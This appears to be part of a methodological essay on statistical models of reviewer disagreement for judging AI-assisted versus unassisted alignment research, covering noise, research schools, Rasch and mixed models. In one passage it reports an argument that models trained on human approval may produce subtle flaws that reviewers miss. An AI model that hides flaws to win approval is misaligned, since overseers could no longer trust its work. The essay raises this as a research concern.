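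I therefore expect the novelty result to have the right sign, but I'm less sure of its size. The estimate of 0.76 points is about 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were half as large, a study of this size would produce a significant estimate (at the 5% level) about 29% of the time, and those significant estimates would average 0.69 points. The similar results from the three analyses don't rule out such an overestimate, because all three use the same reviews.

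## Telling random error from disagreement between research schools

Suppose two large panels of reviewers each compare AI-assisted outputs with unassisted ones. In both panels, reviewers prefer the AI-assisted output 50% of the time, and two reviewers picked at random agree about 50% of the time. In the first panel, every reviewer decides by tossing a coin. In the second, half the reviewers always prefer the AI-assisted output and half always prefer the unassisted one, perhaps because the AI-assisted work is more thorough but less original and the two groups value different things.

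We learn nothing about the outputs from the coin tosses. From the second panel, we could learn that the two kinds of work differ consistently and that reviewers disagree about whether the difference is an improvement. But the win rate and the agreement rate are the same in both panels. The win-rate correction in the previous section doesn't help either, because it assumes that reviewers err independently. (The match is exact only for large panels. With ten reviewers split five and five, agreement would be 44%, because each reviewer has four allies and five opponents.)

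### Repeat judgments and agreement within groups

Researchers can show reviewers some of the same pairs again later. They can also measure agreement separately within and between groups. The table adds a third panel, in which every reviewer has firm opinions about each output but those opinions don't follow any group pattern.

| Panel | Any two reviewers agree | Same reviewer, same pair again | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups |
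|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two opposed groups | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Personal tastes | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

Repeat judgments separate the coin tossers from everyone else, and agreement within groups separates the two opposed groups from a panel of individualists.

Researchers have to group reviewers using something other than the votes being analyzed, such as the reviewers' publications or a questionnaire. Suppose reviewers judge the same five pairs by tossing coins, and a researcher then groups the reviewers by whether they mostly chose the AI-assisted output. Agreement will be about 57% within these groups and 43% between them, even though no real groups exist. To find groups in the votes themselves, researchers can sort reviewers by their votes on half the pairs and measure agreement on the other half.

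A simpler check, which needs no repeats or groups, is to count how often each reviewer chooses the AI-assisted output. If each reviewer judges 20 pairs, about 96% of reviewers who choose by coin toss will pick it between 6 and 14 times, whereas members of the opposed groups will pick it 0 or 20 times. However, this check only detects disagreement about AI-assisted work as a whole. It would miss two schools that disagree about interpretability if both conditions contain equal amounts of it.

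### How much of the disagreement is random

If all disagreement were random, reviewers would agree with each other exactly as often as they agree with themselves. When they agree with themselves more often, the gap comes from stable disagreement. Assuming that random error is equally likely to reverse a reviewer's preference on any pair, we can calculate how often reviewers would agree without it:

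**2 × agreement without random error − 1 = (2 × pairwise agreement − 1) / (2 × self-agreement − 1)**

| Pairwise agreement | Self-agreement | Agreement without random error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 80% | 67% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 53% | 56% | 75% |
| 53% | 80% | 55% |

The last two rows use the agreement rate of TASTE's reviewers before discussion. If their self-agreement was 56%, more careful reading could have raised agreement a great deal. If it was 80%, eliminating every careless mistake would have raised agreement by only two points. The study included no repeat judgments, so we don't know which figure is closer to the true rate.

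Other fields do collect repeat judgments from the same reviewer. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, 65 examiners judged some of the same sets of samples twice, knowingly or not, with a median of 70 other sets in between. They repeated 68% of their 620 conclusions exactly and 92% to within one category, and completely reversed 1%. Most of the random error was in how strongly they stated a conclusion.

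*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a check like this on people who rated how similar two AI responses were. They saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, and gave the same overall rating on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 cases. Reversing the order is useful because someone who always favors the first item would otherwise look consistent. With only 24 repeats, though, the true rate could be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. Ten research reviewers who each repeated 20 pairs would give a margin of error of roughly six percentage points.

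Research proposals are also easier to remember than handwriting samples. A reviewer who recognizes a proposal may repeat their earlier verdict from memory, so self-agreement will probably look too high and random error too small.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein popularized a similar division of disagreement in their 2021 book *Noise*. Their *level noise* is what earlier sections called leniency. *Stable pattern noise* is lasting disagreement about particular cases, and *occasion noise* is random error, such as the effect of a reviewer's mood.

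The squares of these parts add up to the square of the total noise, as *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) explains for doctors who plan radiation treatment. If level noise is 1 point, stable pattern noise 2 points and occasion noise 2 points, total noise is √(1 + 4 + 4), or 3 points. Eliminating level noise would only reduce the total to 2.8 points, while eliminating occasion noise would reduce it to 2.2.

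Authors don't always use these terms for the same calculation. *Precision in the Face of Noise* counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise, while others list it separately. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) measured how much people disagreed about the correct answers in two tests of AI models' common sense. Their modified measure of pattern noise takes the standard deviation of the labels for each question and then the standard deviation of those figures across questions. The result is zero if people split evenly on every question, so this measure would show no pattern noise in the panel with two opposed groups.

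Hesselberg and colleagues apply the same taxonomy to grant reviews and attribute 3.1% of the variance in the amount of disagreement to stable differences between reviewers. This is not the variance in scores, so the figure doesn't measure how much disagreement leniency causes. If one of two reviewers always scores a point higher than the other, both are always half a point from their average. Leniency causes all of their disagreement, yet reviewers account for none of the variance in its amount, because the amount never changes.

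Their other evidence does suggest that leniency mattered little, because adjusting each reviewer's scores to remove it reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. The remaining disagreement mixes stable pattern noise with occasion noise, and they had no repeat reviews to separate the two.

Hesselberg and colleagues also found that in-depth reviews had about 6% less disagreement than ordinary panel reviews, as we would expect if extra time reduces random error. But reviews by specialists in the application's field had about 15% more. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and suggest that experts notice more questions on which informed people differ. Specialists may also have received the most complex applications, so this is weak evidence against the idea that disagreement comes mainly from a lack of knowledge.

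Calling disagreement "noise" also implies a judgment about which disagreement matters. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony defines noise as *unwanted* variability and gives the example of two doctors who make different diagnoses, at least one of which must be wrong. Sibony estimates that only about a quarter of an employee's performance rating reflects performance, and counts each rater's personal response to the employee as part of the noise.

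Treating disagreement as noise is reasonable when raters are supposed to be interchangeable, but it's less clear that researchers from different schools should be. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear instructions or mistakes, and signal if people must draw on their own beliefs and experience to answer. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) similarly distinguishes models that treat judgments as noisy readings of one truth from models that treat them as valid opinions that vary across a population.

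Reviewers of alignment research have to judge some questions that have a true answer, even if nobody knows it yet, such as whether a monitoring technique will work on a more capable model. They also have to decide how much weight to give originality relative to the chance of success, which has no true answer in the same sense.

### Why TASTE's reviewers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded their reviewers' discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column is an interpretation of their categories.

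| Main cause | Share | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer misread the proposal | 17% | Error, mostly random |
| One reviewer didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% | Error, but stable |
| Different empirical expectations | 23% | Stable |
| Different weighting of importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | Stable |
| Both reviewers found the text confusing | 6% | Unclear |
| Ambiguity about how far proposals answered the prompt | 5% | Unclear |
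| Other | 19% | Unclear |

About 44% of the disagreements therefore seem to be stable differences of opinion, 26% are errors and 30% could be either. (The paper's chart gives 18% for "other", probably because of rounding.)

A reviewer who doesn't know about a relevant earlier paper makes an error that isn't random, because they will overrate the same proposal again next week. In repeat judgments, this error would look like stable disagreement, even though the reviewer might change the score immediately after seeing the paper. Repeat judgments can therefore show whether an opinion is stable, but not whether it is well founded.

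Reviewers' differing empirical expectations are also stable, but some will turn out to be wrong. If one reviewer expects a technique to generalize and another doesn't, they could each write down a prediction before anyone runs the experiment. Over time, researchers could learn whose expectations deserve more weight. But no experiment would settle a disagreement about how to weigh novelty against tractability.

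Disagreement caused by confusing text is harder to classify. Two reviewers may interpret an unclear sentence differently because each is guessing and might guess differently another day, or because each has a settled way of reading it. Either way, the remedy is a clearer proposal. If the prompt is ambiguous, the reviewers need clearer instructions.

These percentages are rough. With 129 cases, the margin of error is about seven points on the largest categories, so we can't be confident about their order. An AI model, Fable 5, summarized the discussions, derived the list of causes from its summaries and assigned each disagreement to one cause. Baig and colleagues don't report how often a human would have chosen the same cause.

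In the disagreement described earlier about whether jailbreaks leave traces, one reviewer defended the proposal as a simple first step and said she hadn't seen relevant papers. The other found it unoriginal and cited research that made a competing proposal look more promising. They may have differed in how they weighted the criteria, what earlier work they knew or what results they expected, and a single label would hide the overlap between these causes.

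Reviewers may also defend careless scores with principled reasons. A reviewer who gave a proposal a 2 in a hurry might, when challenged, say that it lacked novelty. The discussion would then look like a disagreement about values, although the same reviewer might have given the proposal a 3 the next day. The true share of stable disagreement may therefore be lower than 44%.

### What alignment schools disagree about

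Baig and colleagues stated one school's criteria unusually explicitly in their instructions to the model that wrote TASTE's proposals. They asked for projects that one or two researchers could finish in four months with a computing budget of $10,000 a month. The results had to be useful to Anthropic and affect what someone would do next. They excluded interpretability work beyond probes (simple tools for reading a model's internal signals) and wrote that "novelty has no intrinsic value." They listed six kinds of method, including red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses), training experiments and engineering, but not mathematical theory.

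Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, emphasize different problems. They argue that researchers in most sciences can correct their mistakes later, but an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They therefore think alignment researchers need methods that work the first time. They want a theory that predicts when training on easy tasks will carry over to hard ones, and better ways to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

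A proposal to use learning theory to study when training carries over to harder tasks would fit Bowkis and colleagues' priorities well. A reviewer who shared those priorities might score it highly, while one who followed the TASTE instructions might mark it down because it was unlikely to produce anything usable in four months. Both reviewers could understand the proposal perfectly, and each could give it the same score again a month later.

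Some disagreement between schools is about facts. Bowkis and colleagues cite an interview with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the suggestion that models trained on a growing range of checkable tasks will also become good at uncheckable ones. They think this is unlikely for tasks on which human judgment is unreliable. Someone who expects it to happen would see less need for research on supervising those tasks.

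These two groups are fairly close. Baig and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for their own work, and researchers at the AI Security Institute wrote some of the proposals that TASTE is based on. Researchers who study idealized agents mathematically or try to reverse-engineer neural networks would probably differ more from both groups.

A school's written criteria may not match its members' preferences. Baig and colleagues had five AI models compare TASTE's proposals on importance, tractability and novelty. The researchers' preferences correlated with novelty at 0.36 to 0.51, depending on the model, but with importance at only 0.07 to 0.23, despite what the instructions said about novelty. The models' own preferences correlated with importance at 0.56 to 0.83 and with novelty at close to zero in most cases. An AI judge can therefore behave like a member of another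 school. But the novelty ratings came from AI models, and two people supplied most of the benchmark's correct answers, so these figures may mainly describe those two people's tastes.

Schools may also explain little of the stable disagreement. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people label text, concludes that individual reactions to particular items may explain more than annotators' characteristics do. But *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found in a case study that certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or consistently diverged, as we would expect if they shared ways of interpreting the material. Researchers can test whether schools matter by comparing agreement within and between schools, then repeating the comparison many times with randomly reassigned school labels. If random labels often produce an equally large gap, there is little evidence that schools matter.

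### The mix of reviewers can decide the result

Suppose there are two schools. On average, reviewers from the first score AI-assisted work 0.6 points higher than unassisted work, and reviewers from the second score it 0.4 points lower. The result of a study then depends on how many reviewers come from each:

| Share from first school | Share from second school | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|
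| 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | +0.1 |
| 40% | 60% | 0 |
| 20% | 80% | −0.2 |

The result in each row is the correct average for a different population of reviewers, and underlying quality, as defined at the start, differs between those populations.

Adding reviewers makes the estimate more precise for a given mix of schools. If reviewers' personal gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each school, and we ignore other errors, an 80/20 mix gives +0.4 with a standard error of 0.16 for ten reviewers and 0.016 for a thousand. The extra reviewers don't bring the estimate closer to +0.1, the answer for an evenly divided field. The variance formula in the previous section accounts for chance in which reviewers a study recruits, but not for a recruitment method that consistently favors one school.

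Luck alone can greatly affect a small panel's result. Suppose a study picks ten reviewers at random from a large, evenly divided field, and every reviewer holds exactly their school's average opinion. The true answer is +0.1, but 17% of such panels would contain three or fewer reviewers from the first school and find that AI-assisted work is worse. Another 21% would contain exactly four and find no difference.

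Researchers can avoid this by recruiting a fixed number of reviewers from each school. If they already have eight from one school and two from the other, they can average each school separately and give the two averages equal weight. The estimate is then correct for an evenly divided field, but its standard error rises from 0.16 to 0.20 because half the result depends on two people.

Anyone combining scores across schools still has to choose how to weight each school. They could weight schools by their number of researchers, by their share of the people who will use the results, or equally. Weighting by size gives a popular school more influence, even if it's popular because it's easier to get funding for. Equal weights give a school of five people as much influence as one of five hundred. More data on the outputs can't show which choice is right, because each choice answers a different question.

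### Score differences between research areas

Large conferences face a related problem, since mostly different people review each topic. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 50,289 papers submitted to ICLR from 2021 to 2026 and asked whether papers with the same average score were equally likely to be accepted in different areas.

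Among papers scoring about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6%, and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%. Xu and colleagues stress that this eightfold ratio is the most extreme in the study. In 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points.

Even the typical gap probably includes a lot of chance. If all 55 topics had the same true acceptance rate, with around 80 papers per topic in that score range, the observed rates of the top five and bottom five topics would still differ by about 18 points. The actual gap was 46 points, but it pools six years, and the score needed for acceptance fell between 2024 and 2026, so topics that became popular recently may look favored.

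The best evidence comes from testing all the topics together while allowing for each paper's score and year. In the strictest version, the test statistic was 180, compared with an average of 146 if topics made no difference (*p* = 0.028). So topics seem to matter, but chance could produce most of the variation between them.

Xu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that papers with equal scores were equally good. Reviewers in some areas may score more harshly, and area chairs may know this and compensate. The chairs may also have used information from the written reviews that the scores didn't capture. Both explanations fit the study's results. But if area chairs do compensate for differences in scoring between areas, a study that simply averages scores lacks that correction.

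Suppose interpretability reviewers score everything one point higher than theory reviewers do. If 80% of the AI-assisted outputs but only 20% of the unassisted ones are about interpretability, the generous reviewers add an average of 0.8 points to the AI-assisted outputs and 0.2 to the unassisted ones. AI-assisted work will look 0.6 points better even if it's no better in either area. Comparing the two conditions within each area removes this false advantage.

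Having both groups of reviewers score a few of the same outputs would reveal the difference in harshness. Xu and colleagues suggest shared papers as one way to link the scales, and note that people given the same written instructions may still use a scale differently.

*The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) gives an example of how a scale can create disagreement between people who share an opinion. Groups of people largely agreed about how severely to punish companies in injury cases when they used a scale from 0 to 6. Their answers in dollars varied enormously, because nobody knew what amount corresponded to "severe". A researcher who saw only the dollar amounts might have inferred a deep moral disagreement.

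### One result or several

A pooled average can hide the most important finding, which is the main reason to report results by school. A pooled result of +0.1 could mean that everyone sees a tiny improvement, or that one school sees a large improvement and the other a large decline. A funder that supports only one school's research would want to know that school's result. Separate results also let readers combine them using their own weights, which they can't do if only the pooled number is reported.

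*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that an argument may have several valid assessments, and that averaging them can erase reasonable minority views. Only 24 of the 103 datasets it reviewed included individual annotations, so readers can't check the published versions of the others for disagreement between groups of annotators.

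One reason to pool the scores is that a laboratory deciding whether to use AI assistance for all its research has to make a single decision. Separate results for each school are also less precise. If ten reviewers are split evenly between two schools, with the same 0.5-point spread within each, the standard error is 0.22 for each school's result and 0.32 for the difference between the schools. The study would probably detect the one-point difference in the example above, but not a difference of 0.3.

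Dividing the data by school also makes chance findings more likely. A study with three schools and four scoring criteria has 12 results. If AI assistance made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was significant at the 5% level. The risk is greater if researchers define the schools after seeing the scores. Many people also don't fit neatly into one school.

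Reporting scores separately for each school can also make a mistake look like a legitimate perspective. If members of one school underrate AI-assisted work because they don't know about a new method, their low scores don't deserve the same respect as low scores that come from a considered difference in values.

These objections justify defining the schools and choosing the weights in advance, but not publishing only the average. If two well-measured schools reach opposite conclusions, the pooled number is a poor summary, however precise it is. A study can still report one pooled result as its main finding, state the mix of reviewers behind it, and give each school's result with its margin of error. It should also release the individual scores where reviewers' privacy allows.

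### When everyone agrees on a mistake

High agreement doesn't show that reviewers are right. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of those physicists would have shown high agreement and high self-agreement on the question, with no opposing schools. Physicists abandoned the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

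The formula relating agreement to accuracy has the same limitation. Two reviewers who are independently right 90% of the time agree on 82% of pairs, and so do two who are right only 10% of the time. The previous section assumed that reviewers are right more than half the time, which is usually sensible but can fail when they share a misconception.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI-generated research makes such failures more likely. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the mistakes that survive training will tend to be ones people don't notice. Suppose each of 100 safety arguments contains one flaw, and reviewers independently catch 90% of obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones.

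| Flaws in the arguments | Flaws a reviewer catches | Two reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 50 obvious, 50 subtle | 50% | 82% |
| 100 subtle | 10% | 82% |

If AI assistance replaces obvious flaws with subtle ones, reviewers go from catching half the flawed arguments to catching a tenth, but their agreement doesn't change. They would also approve far more of the arguments, so a study would probably report that AI assistance had improved the work.

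Agreement between schools is better evidence than agreement within one, provided the schools don't share the assumption in question. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that all seem to show a model is safe but rely on the same theory of how AI models behave. If every reviewer accepts that theory, their approval of all ten provides much less assurance than ten independent results would. A reviewer who rejects the theory would lower the panel's agreement, but might be the only one to notice the problem.

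Some ways of raising agreement could therefore make a panel worse. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people who label videos with AI suggestions, warns that higher agreement can mean either fewer arbitrary differences or the loss of meaningful ones. Research reviewers who all consult the same AI model could also come to agree in either way. Discussion carries a similar risk. Sunstein describes six-person mock juries whose members first recorded individual awards and then agreed on one together. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest individual one, so its members had agreed by moving to an extreme.

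To find out whether reviewers are right, researchers need cases with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them. They also suggest testing AI agents on completed research projects whose results were published too late to be in the agents' training data. Human reviewers could judge similar projects if they hadn't yet seen the results. Both tests can expose mistakes that a whole panel shares. But people can only plant kinds of error they already know about, and a completed project only provides an answer if its conclusions are correct.

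## Rater models that adjust for who did the reviewing

Suppose a lenient reviewer gives two AI-assisted papers 7 and 6, and a severe reviewer gives two unassisted papers 4 and 5. The AI-assisted papers average 2 points higher. Both reviewers also score a fifth paper outside this comparison. The lenient reviewer gives it a 6 and the severe reviewer gives it a 4. If the lenient reviewer scores all papers 2 points higher than the severe reviewer would, the adjusted difference between the two groups is zero.

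A rater model makes this kind of adjustment for every reviewer at once by estimating output quality and reviewer characteristics together. It depends on reviewers having scored some of the same papers, and here they have only one in common. If the severe reviewer had given that paper a 5, the AI-assisted papers would still lead by a point.

### The additive model

The organisers of NeurIPS 2014 used one of the simplest rater models:

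**yᵢⱼ = qᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ**

Here yᵢⱼ is the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i*, qᵢ is the paper's quality, bⱼ is the reviewer's leniency and eᵢⱼ is everything else, including both stable disagreement and random error. *Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017) traces the equation to the statistician Ronald Fisher's 1940 work on crop trials.

A blog post on the conference's method, *reviewer calibration for nips* (2014), explains how the organisers fitted the model to about 6,000 reviews. Each reviewer had only about four papers, too few to estimate their leniency well separately. The organisers therefore assumed that quality, leniency and the remainder each follow a normal distribution, which left four numbers to estimate: the average quality and three variances. The variances can be estimated from pairs of scores, because scores for the same paper are more alike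 when quality varies a lot, and scores from the same reviewer are more alike when leniency does.

This assumption changes the answer in the opening example. Suppose quality, leniency and error all have a variance of 1. Leniency and error are then equally plausible sources of the 2-point gap on the shared paper, so the model attributes half of the gap to each.

| Treatment of leniency | Adjusted difference | Standard error |
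|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2 | 1.4, which is too small |
| Estimated, with a variance of 1 assumed | 1 | 1.7 |
| Estimated from the shared paper alone | 0 | 2.0 |

The same six scores support a lead of 2, 1 or 0, and these estimates are not clearly different from one another. With four shared papers, the last standard error would fall to 1.6, but adding more could not bring it below 1.4 because each condition would still contain only two papers.

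The organisers subtracted each reviewer's estimated leniency from that reviewer's scores and showed area chairs both the raw and the calibrated scores. They also drew 1,000 sets of plausible calibrated scores from the fitted model and counted how often each paper would have been accepted. A study of AI-assisted work could use the same method to estimate the probability that the AI-assisted outputs are better on average.

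Leniency can vary more in some groups of reviewers than in others. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), which studies people's ratings of reviews, therefore estimates the variance in leniency separately for each group of evaluators. The variance in leniency among meta-reviewers was 46% of the variance in the reviews' quality, and among ordinary reviewers it was 43%, so seniority made little difference.

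### Scores as ordered categories

The additive model treats the step from 5 to 6 like the step from 9 to 10, and it can predict an 11 on a ten-point scale. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) credits to Linacre (1989), instead predicts the probability of each score:

**log [P(h) / P(h − 1)] = qᵢ + bⱼ − tₕ**

P(h) is the probability that reviewer *j* gives output *i* the score *h*, and P(h − 1) is the probability of the next score down. The threshold tₕ measures how hard it is to reach *h* from the score below. Researchers usually subtract a reviewer's severity, which is leniency with the sign reversed, and subtract each criterion's difficulty if there are several criteria.

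Suppose a three-point scale has thresholds of −1 and 1. A middling output has a quality of 0 and a strong one has 3, while an average reviewer has a leniency of 0 and a severe one has −1.

| Output and reviewer | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middling, average | 21% | 58% | 21% | 2.00 |
| Middling, severe | 47% | 47% | 6% | 1.60 |
| Strong, average | 0% | 12% | 88% | 2.88 |
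| Strong, severe | 1% | 27% | 72% | 2.71 |

Severity lowers the middling output's score by 0.40 points and the strong output's by only 0.17, because most reviewers give the strong output the top score anyway. An additive model would correct both scores by the same amount.

To fit this model, researchers need reviewers whose assignments overlap and enough uses of every score. *Application of the Multi-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate the Chief Resident Selection* describes a hospital survey in which 55 raters assessed six candidates. The most lenient and most severe raters were 4.43 units apart, which means that, for the same candidate, the most lenient rater's odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring ratings were about 84 times the most severe rater's. Five raters gave "excellent" on every question to everyone they rated. Their answers show that they were lenient, but not how lenient or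 which candidate they preferred, and the software gave those answers minimal weight.

The thresholds can also reveal a badly designed scale when agreement alone would not. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments for hate speech. On a question about violence, the models agreed well (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758), but the thresholds were out of order, so a higher answer was sometimes easier to reach than the one below it.

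Sachdeva and Boudol also placed the models on a scale set by human annotators. They fixed the quality values of 70 reference comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, and estimated only each model's severity. Alignment researchers could similarly have many people score a few reference outputs, then ask every new reviewer to score some of them.

Ordered probit is a close relative of the Rasch model. It assumes that a reviewer forms an impression on a continuous scale and reports the category it falls into:

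**score = h when cₕ₋₁ < qᵢ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ ≤ cₕ**

The cutpoints cₕ₋₁ and cₕ are the boundaries of category *h*. Since impressions have no natural units, researchers usually fix the variance of *e* at 1 and the average quality at 0. Huang used this model, without bⱼ, for the ICLR scores discussed earlier, and set new cutpoints each year because the conference kept changing its scale. The lowest cutpoint for 2021 was poorly determined because only 14 of 11,488 reviews gave a 1, but this didn't affect the estimated share of variance from quality.

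### Reviewers with different precision or scales

Some reviewers are more careful or better informed than others. We can account for this by letting the variance of eᵢⱼ differ by reviewer, as σⱼ², and weighting each score by 1/σⱼ². If one reviewer's typical error is 1 point and another's is 2, the first reviewer's score gets four times the weight. If the first gives a 6 and the second a 4, the weighted average is 5.6 instead of 5, and the standard error falls from 1.12 to 0.89.

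Estimating σⱼ takes many scores per reviewer, and one value per reviewer may be too simple. *PeerReview4All* (2018) argues that conferences cover too many fields for a reviewer to be equally competent on every paper, so it lets the error variance differ for each pairing of reviewer and paper. A study could not estimate that many variances from the scores alone and would need outside information about expertise.

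MacKay and colleagues ask reviewers to state the uncertainty of each score. This works only if reviewers judge their own uncertainty well, since an overconfident reviewer gets too much weight. In 2013, the NeurIPS organisers found that adding reviewers' confidence to their model didn't improve its predictions of held-out scores. Huang found that more confident ICLR reviewers scored slightly lower, but including confidence reduced the estimated share of variance due to quality by only 0.016 to 0.030.

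A more serious problem arises when reviewers come from different schools of thought. Suppose four reviewers share an outlook and a fifth doesn't. The fifth reviewer's scores will lie further from the consensus, so the model will estimate a larger error variance for that person. If it estimates a variance of 4 for the fifth reviewer and 1 for each of the others, the fifth reviewer's weight falls from 20% to 6%, no matter how careful that reviewer is.

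Reviewers may also use more or less of the scale, which we can represent with a stretch factor aⱼ:

**yᵢⱼ = aⱼ(qᵢ + eᵢⱼ) + bⱼ**

A single shared paper can't identify both aⱼ and bⱼ. In *Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews*, Tan, Bei and colleagues (2021) prove that, without random error, this model recovers quality exactly only if the reviewers can be merged step by step into one group that covers all the papers. Each step must join groups that have at least two papers in common.

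Suppose the reviewers in the opening example share a second paper, which the lenient one scores 3 and the severe one scores 2. Their average gap is now 1.5 points, so the additive model leaves the AI-assisted papers ahead by 0.5. But on both shared papers, the lenient reviewer's score is 1.5 times the severe reviewer's. Multiplying the unassisted papers' scores of 4 and 5 by 1.5 gives 6 and 7.5, which puts the AI-assisted papers behind by 0.25. Both models are reasonable, and two shared papers aren't enough to tell which is right.

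### Viewpoints and groups

None of these models separates stable disagreement from random error. A viewpoint model does so for disagreement that follows a pattern:

**yᵢⱼ = qᵢ + bⱼ + wⱼvᵢ + eᵢⱼ**

Here vᵢ is output *i*'s position on some dimension, such as 1 for interpretability and −1 for theory, and wⱼ is how strongly reviewer *j* favors the positive end. In the table of 12 scores near the start, the three reviewers have *w* values of 1, 0 and −1, and wⱼvᵢ reproduces all of their stable disagreement.

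A researcher who knows each output's topic can supply vᵢ and estimate only wⱼ. Otherwise the model must estimate both from the scores, which takes many reviewers who have scored many of the same outputs. Twelve scores aren't nearly enough, because the additive model already uses six parameters and an unknown viewpoint adds four, leaving two degrees of freedom for estimating error. A model this flexible can fit a "viewpoint" to pure noise, so researchers should check whether the model predicts scores they left out of the fit.

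Even unlimited data wouldn't determine where the center of the dimension lies. If we add 0.5 to every reviewer's *w* and subtract 0.5vᵢ from every output's quality, the predicted scores don't change. Quality therefore means quality to a reviewer whose *w* is zero, and someone has to decide who that is, which amounts to deciding how to weight the schools. If 80% of AI-assisted outputs and 20% of unassisted ones are about interpretability, moving the center by 0.5 changes the measured difference in quality between the two groups by 0.6 points.

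If researchers already know each reviewer's school, they can estimate a separate quality for each school:

**yᵢⱼ = qᵢₛ + bⱼ + eᵢⱼ**

In this equation, *s* is reviewer *j*'s school and qᵢₛ is output *i*'s average score from that school. Separating qᵢₛ from error requires that a good number of outputs each have at least two reviewers from the same school. If one school scores everything a point lower, we can't tell from the data whether its members are severe or think less of the whole field. But either way, the difference they see between AI-assisted and unassisted work is unaffected, as long as the same members score both.

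### Adding the comparison to the model

To compare the two conditions, we can split quality into a difference between conditions and whatever variation remains:

**yᵢⱼ = μ + Dxᵢ + rᵢ + bⱼ + gⱼxᵢ + eᵢⱼ**

The average score is μ, and xᵢ is ½ for AI-assisted outputs and −½ for unassisted ones, so *D* is the average difference between them. The remaining quality of each output is rᵢ, with variance *Q*. Reviewer *j*'s personal gap is gⱼ, with variance *G*. We can separate personal gaps from leniency only if reviewers score outputs in both conditions, and from ordinary error only if they score several in each. In the R package lme4, the model is `score ~ condition + (1 | output) + (1 + condition | reviewer)`.

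Studies differ in how fully they adjust for reviewers. *ScholarEval* (2025), which compares two AI systems that evaluate research ideas, gives each expert a separate average because some rate consistently higher than others. *Small Language Models can Outperform Humans in Short Creative Writing* (2024) also lets the difference between human and AI writing vary by assessor and by the title of the piece.

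The mixed model in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* estimates an AI advantage in novelty of 0.76 points, with a standard error of 0.33. Reviewer leniency has a variance of 0.80, about twice the 0.41 for ideas. The paper doesn't report a variance for personal gaps, but as noted earlier, those gaps would add little uncertainty in this study.

The model's result for expected effectiveness is less convincing. It gives an AI advantage of 0.31 points (p = 0.027) with a standard error of 0.14, but the standard error on the same criterion is 0.24 for the hand-picked AI ideas, even though both sets contain 49 ideas. Such a large difference might mean that the software had trouble fitting the model, so the p-value needs checking with another method.

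When a study has few reviewers, its confidence interval depends heavily on the multiplier applied to the standard error. Suppose three reviewers each score many outputs from both conditions, and their average scores differ between conditions by 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5 points. The mean difference is 0.5 and its standard error is 0.58. The usual multiplier of 1.96 gives a 95% interval from −0.6 to 1.6, but the correct multiplier for three reviewers is 4.3, which gives an interval from −2.0 to 3.0.

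The study should report the spread of reviewers' gaps as well as *D*. If the average gap is 0.5 points and the standard deviation is 1, about 69% of reviewers would favor AI-assisted work and 31% unassisted work. The study should also report the unadjusted difference and how many outputs link the reviewers, so readers can see how much the adjustment changed the result and how much data supports it.

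### Choosing the numbers of reviewers and outputs

A generalizability study estimates each source of variance in a pilot, then uses the estimates to design the main study. The pilot needs a different kind of data for each source:

| Source of variance | What the pilot needs | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of outputs | Several reviewers per output | More outputs |
| Leniency | Reviewers who share outputs | The same reviewers in both conditions |
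| Personal gaps | Reviewers who score several outputs in each condition | More reviewers |
| Stable disagreement about an output | Repeat scores | More reviewers per output |
| Random error | Repeat scores | More reviewers per output, or repeat scores |

Suppose the pilot finds a variance of 0.9 for stable disagreement and 0.6 for random error. If four reviewers each score an output once, the error variance of their average score is (0.9 + 0.6)/4, or 0.38. If two reviewers each score it twice, the error variance is 0.9/2 + 0.6/4, or 0.60. Both plans use four reviews, but the second has more error because repeat scores from the same reviewer don't average out stable disagreement.

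The pilot can also show whether to spend the next hour on a new output or another review. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of reviews per output is

**√[(*E*/*Q*) × (cost of an output / cost of a review)]**

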